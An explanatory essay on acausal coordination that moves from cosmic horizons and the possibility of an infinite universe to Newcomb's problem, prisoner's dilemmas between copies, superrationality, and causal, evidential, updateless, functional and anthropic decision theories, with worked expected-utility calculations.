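# Acausal coordination between distant intelligences: how an agent might act on preferences about regions it cannot control

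## Regions an agent cannot reach, and why it might care about them

Acausal coordination is a proposed way for agents to act together without any contact. They exchange no messages and cannot reward or punish each other, and in the most important cases nothing one agent does will ever physically affect the region where the other lives. Each acts on what it can work out about the other. An agent here is anything that chooses in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Philosophers have argued about the underlying puzzles since 1969. The idea that whole civilisations might coordinate this way is more recent and draws on cosmology, since most of the universe seems to lie beyond anything that people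 on Earth could ever affect.

### The limit of physical reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A light signal that leaves Earth today will reach the nearer galaxies, but it will never reach those past a certain distance because the space ahead of it grows too fast. Nothing travels faster than light, so the same limit applies to spacecraft and every other kind of effect. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls everything inside this limit the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years.

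We can observe much more of the universe than we can affect. The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to arrive since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. (The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, but the matter that emitted the oldest light has since moved away, and distances here are present-day ones.) Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the two regions differ more in volume than in radius. Ord estimates that the observable region contains about 400 billion galaxies and the affectable region about 20 billion, or a little under 5 percent before rounding. About three more galaxies move out of reach each year. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be within reach. An agent that wants a reply is limited to half the radius of the affectable region, about 8.2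 billion light years.

A galaxy can be visible and still be out of reach. The boundary falls at a redshift of about 1.8, according to a chapter on expansion in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), so light from there arrives with 2.8 times its original wavelength. Astronomers see the galaxies beyond it as they were billions of years ago, but the light those galaxies emit now will never reach Earth.

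These numbers assume that dark energy, the unknown component behind the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which cosmologists now dispute. In 2025, an analysis of three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps tens of millions of galaxies, suggested that dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the result. The cosmologist George Efstathiou told him that the team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model of changing dark energy to the data and found a 93.8 percent probability that expansion will eventually reverse. That figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions.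 In the single best fit, expansion never reverses, and the result gives no date for a reversal.

If dark energy faded only mildly, the limit on how far a traveller could reach would stay roughly where it is. If the expansion stopped accelerating for good, there would be no finite limit on the number of galaxies a traveller could reach, although Ord expects that the traveller would eventually meet other civilisations on every side. If the universe collapsed, light would have only a finite time to travel, so there would still be a limit, but at a different distance. For now the expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) reported in June in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*. The radius of 16.5 billion light years may well need revision, but the philosophical argument does not depend on it, because even with no limit, a signal that takes a hundred billion years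 to arrive is little help to an agent that has to decide today.

### How much lies beyond, and who might live there

Unreachable regions matter to the argument only if somebody lives in them. The more agents there are, the better the chance that some of them reason alike, which is why the 2017 proposal is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) collects the main reasons to expect other advanced civilisations or still more powerful beings, whose dominant members he calls the cosmic host. These reasons vary greatly in strength.

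The most straightforward argument for an infinite universe comes from geometry. If space is flat or "open" (curved like a saddle), is much the same everywhere, and does not wrap round on itself, then it is infinite. In such a space, anything with some fixed chance of arising in a given region, however small, arises infinitely often, including civilisations. An essay in Nautilus distinguishes whether infinitely many galaxies like the Milky Way exist from whether particles from here could ever reach infinitely many of them.

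Measurements fit a flat space. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), a review of the recent data, finds no robust evidence of curvature in most measurements of the later universe. Earlier data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, had suggested a closed space, which curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and is therefore finite. More recently, the DESI team reported in *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) a mild preference for an open universe, at about two standard deviations, but still considers its results consistent with flatness. Flat and open spaces are both infinite under the conditions above, so the difference between them matters less here than it does to cosmologists.

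Observations of the visible universe cannot establish that the whole is infinite. A space that looks flat may have a curvature too slight to detect, and if it is closed, it is finite, though enormous. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* notes that horizons limit what observation can determine about geometry on the largest scales, except in a "small universe" that wraps round so tightly that astronomers already see all of it. Otherwise the whole is much larger than the visible part, but calling it infinite is an extrapolation. This matters because in a finite universe the number of civilisations depends on how rarely life arises, which nobody knows.

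A second reason to think unreachable regions exist is inflation, a burst of much faster expansion that many cosmologists place before the familiar phase of the Big Bang. In some versions of the theory, inflation produced a vast or infinite number of other universes. The evidence here is much less direct, because it would have to support both inflation and a version of it that produces other universes.

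Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, which would guarantee a great many inhabited branches. But each branch carries a weight, and Bostrom points out that the branches with other civilisations might have so little weight that the interpretation does not change the expected amount of distant civilisation. Physicists have not agreed on whether to accept the interpretation.

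Bostrom also gives significant probability to the hypothesis that the world people observe is a computer simulation, run by at least one simulator outside it. This rests on a philosophical argument rather than observation. If the hypothesis is true, the simulator could presumably intervene anywhere in the simulated world, but the inhabitants could not reach the simulator's world.

Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that an agent should treat its own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. This would considerably raise the odds that the world contains many observers. Others reject the assumption, and the argument from geometry does not depend on it.

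### Control and influence

An agent controls a region directly when it can bring about what it wants there by physical means. It may lack this control because the region is too far away or because it chooses not to interfere. Bostrom gives the example of a couple who hope that their child will take over the family farm. Even if a legal serum could guarantee this, they might refuse to use it out of respect for the child, and go on hoping. A simulator with reasons not to interfere would be in a similar position.

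Acausal influence is a relation in which one agent's choice bears on another's without any physical effect passing between them. For example, two civilisations might be more than 125.8 billion light years apart, so far that, on Ord's figures, no event in one place ever shares a past or a future with any event in the other. The first civilisation has spare planets and does not care about gardens, but it believes that the second does. It decides to plant gardens on those planets if and only if it concludes, from its best model of the second civilisation, that the second protects its wild animals. If the second civilisation works out that somebody is reasoning in this way, it has a new reason to protect its animals.

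This arrangement is hard to achieve because the first civilisation must predict the second quite well, and the second must have reason to believe that it can. The second must also care about gardens it will never see.

### Having a stake in a place one can never visit

That last requirement is about values. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose there is a famine now in a galaxy 30 billion light years away, well outside the affectable region. Miriam's utility function subtracts one point for every hungry person anywhere, while Tom's counts only hungry people on Earth. If a million people in that galaxy get enough to eat, the world is a million points better by Miriam's measure, even though she will never hear of it, and no better by Tom's.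 If the rulers of that galaxy would end the famine on condition that somebody on Earth did them a favour, Miriam would have a reason to do it and Tom would not.

Miriam's values are universe-wide, meaning they count an outcome the same wherever it happens, while Tom's are local. Two agents can have local values that sound identical and still have nothing to offer each other. In Bostrom's example, many superintelligences (artificial minds far more capable than humans) all have the preference "I want high reward". Adding another with the same preference doesn't help the existing ones, because the "I" in its preference refers only to itself.

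Miriam wants the famine to end for its own sake, so her preference is non-instrumental. An instrumental preference about a distant region is a wish for something there because of what it leads other agents to do. For instance, Miriam might want the rulers of that galaxy to become good at predicting strangers, because only rulers who can predict her have a reason to feed their people in return for a favour they will never see her do. In Bostrom's own example, one agent wants a second to behave in a certain way because a third is modelling the second and will respond.

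Even Tom can have a reason to care how the inhabitants of a remote galaxy behave, if a third party whose actions affect Earth will treat Earth better or worse depending on that behavior. The reason is only instrumental, since Tom doesn't care about the galaxy for its own sake.

### Expected utility and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent seldom knows how things will turn out, and it can know a region out of reach only by inference. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Bostrom observes that people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to use for their goals over a 1 percent chance of a hundred galaxies. For an agent whose utility equals the number of galaxies, both options have an expected utility of 1 (1 × 1 and 0.01 × 100). If utility grows only as the square root of the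 number, the certain galaxy still has an expected utility of 1, but the gamble has 0.01 × 10, or 0.1.

The harder problem is that the other agent is choosing too. Game theory's best-known model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by informing. For two distant civilisations, cooperating could mean spending some resources on what the other values, and defecting could mean keeping everything for one's own projects. The usual numbers are these, with the first civilisation's utility given first in each pair:

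| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the second civilisation cooperates. Cooperating gives the first civilisation an expected utility of 3*p*, while defecting gives it 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore gives it 1 + *p* more, whatever the value of *p*. The second civilisation can make the same calculation, so both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

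People on Earth usually get out of such situations through contracts, reputations or the prospect of meeting again. All of these need contact, and civilisations beyond each other's horizons have none. The calculation also assumes the same *p* for both acts. If the second civilisation thinks very much as the first does, the first may learn something about what the second will do from its own inclination to cooperate, although it has caused nothing there. This raises the question of whether a choice in one place can be a reason to expect something different in the other.

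## What your choice tells you about a copy's choice (1969 to 1985)

An agent's choice can be evidence about something it does not affect. William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised a puzzle with two boxes that led philosophers to argue about whether anyone should act on such evidence. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. After Nozick published it in 1969, so many people took it up that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

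### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being that is extremely good at predicting people's choices. In the usual version, a player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has already predicted her choice. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put the $1 million inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what the opaque box contains.

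Players who take only the opaque box almost always find a million dollars in it, while players who take both almost always go home with a thousand, which seems to favor taking one box. The argument for taking both is that the million is either there or it isn't, and in both cases two boxes contain $1,000 more than one. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, meaning it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Nozick reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but people split about evenly on which answer was right, and many thought the other half were being silly.

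Dominance reasoning can go wrong. A student might reason that, whether she passes or fails tomorrow's exam, she would be happier if she had spent tonight at the cinema, but this ignores the effect of studying on her result. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about Newcomb's problem found a similar flaw in the argument for taking both boxes. It assumes that the million is equally likely to be there whatever the player does, which is false when the predictor is so good. Defenders of taking both boxes answer that the cases differ because studying changes the exam result, while the player's choice doesn't change what is in the box. Both sides agree that the choice is evidence about what is in the box, but they disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act.

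### Two formulas for expected utility

Let *S* stand for a possible state of whatever the act cannot affect, such as a full or an empty box, and let *u*(*A*, *S*) be the utility of doing act *A* in that state. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose physical effects she expects to be best. It weights each state by its probability, *P*(*S*), without letting the act change that probability:

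CDT value of *A* = Σ *P*(*S*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news about how the world is. It uses *P*(*S* | *A*), the probability of the state given that she does *A*:

EDT value of *A* = Σ *P*(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Suppose the being is right 99 percent of the time, whichever option the player chooses, and utility equals dollars. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. Under CDT, if the player assigns probability *q* to the million being in its box, taking one box is worth *q* million dollars and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

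People who take one box point out that they end up richer. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that a player never has a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it is either already there or not. On this view, the predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly, so their wealth doesn't show that they choose well.

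*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against this position by asking what a player who has settled on both boxes is trying to achieve. She expects to get a thousand dollars, so she can't be aiming at the million. The paper claims that her only remaining aim is to get more than she would have got by taking one box, and that this aim cannot justify her choice. A committed two-boxer will probably say that getting more is exactly what she wants, so the argument is unlikely to change her mind.

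### A fellow prisoner in place of the predictor

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) connects Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma, using the fact that people who think alike are common, unlike superhuman predictors. Lewis starts with a dilemma between two people in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and anyone who leaves it causes the other to receive $1 million. Each person can therefore have $1,000 and may also get $1 million. Nothing they do now can affect whether they get the million, which they will receive if and only if the other person leaves the $1,000.

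In Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction instead. Lewis removed this difference by arguing first that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to make one. The best such process would be to build a replica of the player, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is also a human being in the same situation.

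Even an inaccurate replica is enough to make the prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis showed that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree whenever the average reliability of the predictive process exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5005 for these sums. He concluded that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas are the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems. His argument implies that a person who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a partner who is similar enough. Lewis was not arguing for cooperation, since he thought a prisoner should take the thousand even if his partner was certain to decide as he did.

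José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the two problems conflict. If a player is sure that her partner will choose as she does, she no longer treats the two unequal outcomes as possible, and without them she hardly faces a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is somewhat persuasive if the partner is a perfect replica. But Lewis's argument needs a reliability of only 0.5005, and at that level all four outcomes are still possible.

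### How similar the other player must be

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required similarity is much higher. Let *p* now be the probability that a near-copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3*p*, since the agent gets 3 if the copy matches her and nothing if it doesn't. Defecting is worth 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. She therefore cooperates when 3*p* exceeds 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* exceeds 5/7 (about 71 percent). At 90 percent, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so she cooperates. At 60 percent, the values are 1.8 and 2.6, so she defects.

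Under CDT she defects even if *p* is 1, because she gives the copy the same chance of cooperating whichever act she considers, just as the first civilisation did in the earlier calculation.

Using one number for both acts is a simplification. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 if the agent does and 0.6 if she does not. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 3.4, so EDT favours defection even against this very cooperative partner. The case for cooperation rests on the correlation between the choices, which is the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3. With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperation only when the correlation is greater than (1 + *b*)/3, where *b* is the chance that the other player cooperates when the agent defects, so the correlation must always be more than a third.

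### Hofstadter's game by post

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wanted to see whether clever people would cooperate based only on their similarity to one another. For his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he wrote to twenty friends. Each had to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would count against all nineteen others, with the standard payoffs in dollars. He told them to consult nobody and to telephone their answers the same day. If all of them cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95.

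Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate. Most of the defectors he quotes gave some version of the dominance argument, although one had lost a night's sleep looking for a way round it. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on how cooperation succeeds in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators' reasons had little to do with similarity either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third flipped a coin.

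Hofstadter had hoped the players would reason differently. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone determines what to do in the game, every ideally rational player must reach the same answer, so either all cooperate or all defect. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate. He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. The argument is meant to hold even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes.

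The argument is incomplete, because the fact that all ideal reasoners reach the same answer does not settle which answer they reach. If CDT is correct, they all defect. A child who wants the answer to be 49 can't make it 49 by writing 49. To get from "we will all do the same" to "so I should cooperate", a player has to compare the two acts by what each would indicate about what the others will do. In a symmetric game, this is what an agent following EDT does when *p* is 1.

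Superrational players may act differently from one another, because the method they share can involve chance. In another of Hofstadter's examples, twenty people who cannot communicate may each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if more than one claims it. Each should roll a twenty-sided die and claim the money only if one particular number comes up. The chance that exactly one person claims it is then about 37 percent. Randomising does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players both cooperate with probability *x*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which is highest when *x* is 1.

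His letter was a weak test of all this, because the twenty players were all his friends and, as he later regretted, he had not stressed that everyone was to rely on reasoning alone. A little doubt can grow even among players who would like to cooperate. His friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody pushes a button. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. A player who wavers slightly may infer that the others are wavering too, which makes pushing look safer and gives that player more reason to waver. Wolf said he would push even if the other players were all logicians.

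### Good news that does no good

The standard objection to EDT is that it leads an agent to seek good news rather than good results. In the best-known example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that some people have from birth causes both a fatal disease and a tendency to smoke. Suppose that 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have the lesion, that the disease reduces utility by 100 units and that smoking adds 10. Under EDT, smoking has a value of 10 − 90, or −80, and abstaining a value of −10, so the agent abstains. Under CDT she smokes. Abstaining seems foolish, since it doesn't change whether she has the lesion and only deprives her of the pleasure of smoking.

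If the example is sound, cooperating with a near-copy looks suspect for the same reason. The copy's cooperation would be good news, but the agent would have done nothing to bring it about.

Defenders of EDT often reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably causes smoking by making people want to smoke. An agent who notices this desire, the "tickle", already has evidence that she may have the lesion. Among people who feel the same desire, those who go on to smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't, so she may as well smoke. Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), discusses an everyday case. Someone wakes up with all her clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are mostly late already, but they run because they know they are late. She doesn't know whether she is late, so she would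 learn nothing about the time from running.

Ahmed points out that the defence assumes an agent can see everything that goes into her decision. If the lesion influenced her without her noticing, the act itself might still be evidence that she has it. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence at length in 1982, concluded that EDT, properly applied, gives the same advice as CDT. If he was right, EDT offers no special reason to cooperate with a copy.

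EDT favours cooperation only if the correlation between the agent's choice and the others' choices still holds given everything she knows when she chooses. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's players, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical, correctly predicted six or seven cooperators, and defected. Hofstadter thought Buresh had not taken the reasoning far enough. But Buresh had already learned what he could about the others from his own inclinations, and it isn't clear that he would have learned anything more from his final choice.

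### Two copies too far apart to signal

Defenders of EDT tend to reply with cases in which almost nothing would break the correlation. Leslie (1991) adapted Lewis's argument to a universe in which his perfect double lives in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here, because his double cannot fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He granted that it is not true causation but held that it is just as good for making sure that things get done.

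In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a version with a prisoner's dilemma. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy, places the two so far apart that no signal can arrive before both have chosen, and gives them the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. Barring a malfunction, they will make the same choice, so either both get a million or both get a thousand. If each had a whiteboard, the agent would also fail to write something different from its copy, however hard it tried.

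An agent that follows CDT still defects. If it starts out 99 percent sure that the copy will defect, it values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000. Carlsmith objects that it should expect neither sum, because it will get $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. Being unsure which of the two it is would not lead a CDT agent to cooperate either, because each cares only about its own money.

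Carlsmith's twin case also differs from the smoking lesion. He imagines the agent practising with play money, choosing on any whim, and the copy still matching every choice. If a person could refuse to smoke a million times, on any whim, and never turn out to have the lesion, her choice would begin to look like a way of controlling the lesion, and abstaining would seem less foolish. But if the correlation broke down as soon as she chose for odd reasons, it would be a poor basis for abstaining.

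The argument is most convincing for exact copies, which real agents are unlikely to have. Carlsmith thinks cooperation can still make sense when the copying is slightly faulty or when one copy wears a red hat and the other a blue one, but he accepts that the intuition weakens as the copies become less alike. He is confident that CDT is wrong but only weakly inclined to think EDT is better. Functional and updateless decision theory, which others had already developed, also favour cooperation with an exact copy.

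Ahmed makes the same argument against CDT without any copies. Suppose the past and the laws of nature fix every choice. An agent must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to make her take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if this is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first is better whatever the past was like, so under CDT she takes it. But if she takes it, the proposition is false, and she is certain to lose $1. An agent who takes the second bet is certain to win $1.

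Fusco defends CDT against this family of arguments, focusing on Adam Elga's 2022 version. The defence relies on how an agent's probabilities can shift as she becomes surer what she will do. Under the simple CDT formula above, such shifts would not help her with Ahmed's bet, because the first bet comes out ahead at every probability.

Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. The most recent PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about it in late 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered, 39 percent chose two boxes and 31 percent chose one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the rest chose some other answer, and another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, the shares had barely changed.

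Decision theorists lean much more heavily towards two boxes. Of the 48 who answered, 73 percent chose both boxes and 21 percent chose one. Studying the problem may lead people to CDT, or people who already favour CDT may be more likely to take up decision theory. The survey did not include prisoner's dilemmas with copies, and someone who takes both boxes might still hesitate to defect against an exact duplicate. Later writers have argued that an agent who thinks CDT is probably right should sometimes act on EDT as a wager, when enough distant agents resemble her.

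## Choosing as if one had already been predicted (2001 to 2017)

Your choices can matter to a distant agent that doesn't resemble you if it can predict you, as the being in Newcomb's problem can, and act on the prediction. Such an agent can also work out what you would do in situations that never arise, so your whole policy matters to it, meaning what you would do in each situation you might face. CDT and EDT evaluate one act at a time, in the situation the decision-maker is already in, and this can leave their followers much worse off.

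Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how agents following CDT or EDT can do badly when others predict their choices. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect a lie with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1 million. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises, a policy of paying costs the agent $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while a policy of not paying costs $990,000. Once the agent is in the city, though, paying only makes her $1,000 poorer. An agent following CDT therefore keeps the money. So does one following EDT, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000.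 Both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* gave Newcomb's problem the same structure and argued that a choice can serve a goal without causing it. In his version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects the player, on seeing two full boxes, to leave the thousand behind. EDT recommends taking one box in the original problem but both boxes here, because the player can already see the million and the player's choice gives no further evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded before seeing the boxes.

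### One sum on two calculators

Much of the later work first appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, which neither CDT nor EDT does. He outlined his answer, timeless decision theory (TDT), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009).

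Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both working out 123 × 456. You know exactly how each is built and what state it starts in, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself. A standard causal diagram, which draws arrows from causes to effects, implies that if you know all the causes of two events, you can learn nothing more about one from the other. Yet if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky inferred that the diagram is missing the answer to the multiplication, on which both displays depend.

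TDT adds such items to the diagram, including one for the result of the agent's own decision-making. To evaluate an act, the agent imagines that this result is different and follows the consequences wherever the same computation occurs. An accurate predictor's model of the agent works like the second calculator, so the agent takes one box. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so she smokes.

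### The counterfactual mugging

An agent following TDT still takes what she has learned about her situation as given. This is a problem in a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's choices, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had no warning and will never meet Omega again.

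Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100. Nesov added that the coin is deterministic, so readers can't assume that a copy of them in another branch of reality has collected the $10,000.

Omega needs to be only slightly better than chance at predicting for paying to be the better policy. If Omega is right with probability *a* whether you would pay or refuse, the expected value beforehand is 5,000*a* − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − *a*) for refusing, so paying is better whenever *a* exceeds 0.505.

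CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theory had open problems, one of which Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved.

### Choosing a policy before learning where one is

Dai set out his solution, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). He asked how an AI should choose if it knows its own program, *S*, and has an input, *X*, that contains all its memories and observations. The output *S* returns for *X* affects every program that runs *S* on *X*, and a universe that contains the AI can be treated as one of these programs. For each possible output, the AI estimates how the programs on a list it cares about would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

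An ordinary agent that learns the coin fell tails drops the heads world from its calculation. Dai's agent drops a world only if its output makes no difference there. In the mugging, its output affects the heads world through Omega's prediction, so the agent pays.

This first version chose an output for one input at a time, which was a defect. Suppose that two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2, and that each gets $10 only if they pick different options. Considering the best response to "1" alone doesn't ensure that the copy who sees "2" will do the opposite. In 2010 Dai revised the theory to choose all the responses together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the result as a formula. The agent first calculates, for every policy *f*,

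EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *E* stands for a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent assigns to that history if its policy is *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the history's utility. It finds the policy with the highest total and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it has received. In other words, UDT tells an agent to follow the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned anything about its own situation.

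An agent that follows UDT can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example, an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn. Its best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that remain, as ordinary updating also recommends. UDT and ordinary updating recommend different choices when an agent's response in one situation affects how it fares in another.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) was less a repair of UDT than an attempt to state what these theories had in common in terms that academic philosophers use. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as CDT with one change. Let do(…) mean changing one item in the agent's model of the world, along with everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest alone. If *V* is the utility the agent ends up with, E(*V*) its expected value and *x* what she has observed, then:

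CDT value of *a* = E(*V* | do(act = *a*), *x*)

FDT value of *a* = E(*V* | do(output of FDT given *x* = *a*))

The CDT agent takes *x* as a fact about the world and imagines changing her physical act. The FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision procedure wherever somebody runs or predicts it, and uses *x* only to determine which output to change. When she sees two full boxes, she asks what would happen if her procedure's output at that sight were to take one box. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable and she takes the thousand whenever the other box is empty, that output is worth $990,010 and taking both is worth $11,000, so she leaves the thousand behind.

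| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Newcomb's problem, two full transparent boxes | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | keep the money | keep the money | pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies a calculator's answer depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the answer had been different. If two calculators both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. Subjunctive dependence can also hold between things with no shared history. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might both discover arithmetic and build calculators that agree, and two species might likewise adopt the same decision theory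 independently.

One of their arguments for FDT is that people who expect to face the transparent boxes would bind themselves to take only one box if they could, whether they follow CDT or EDT. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it is rational to behave predictably as if one had. Defenders of standard decision theory had already said, about related cases, that a rule is not at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected.

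### Cooperation between agents who are not copies

Stuart Armstrong applied updateless reasoning to agents who don't know which of several people they are. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) discusses a puzzle in which a fair coin determines whether one person is created (heads) or two identical people are created in separate rooms (tails). Each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who wakes in such a room should assign heads a probability of a half or a third.

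Armstrong avoids the dispute by asking which policy would have looked best from outside. Suppose that everyone created buys at a price of *x* pounds. If the total gain matters, the policy is worth ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*), or 1 − 3*x*/2, so they should buy below 67 pence. If the average gain per person matters, it is worth ½ − *x*, so they should buy only below 50 pence. The right price therefore depends on how much the people care about one another, and they can work it out without first settling the probability of heads.

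Identical people can rely on making the same decision. To extend the theory to people who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they choose in a way that makes it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents who both believe "we will make the same choice" will both cooperate, so the belief is true. If they both believe "we will make opposite choices", each expects to do better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false.

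An agent follows anthropic decision theory (ADT) if it adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then chooses the best act given that linking. Two such agents can cooperate even if they differ and never interact. If one buyer values the coupon 5 pence more than the other does, both can still assume at most prices that they will decide alike. The exception is between about 67 and 72 pence, where that assumption could lead one to buy and the other not to.

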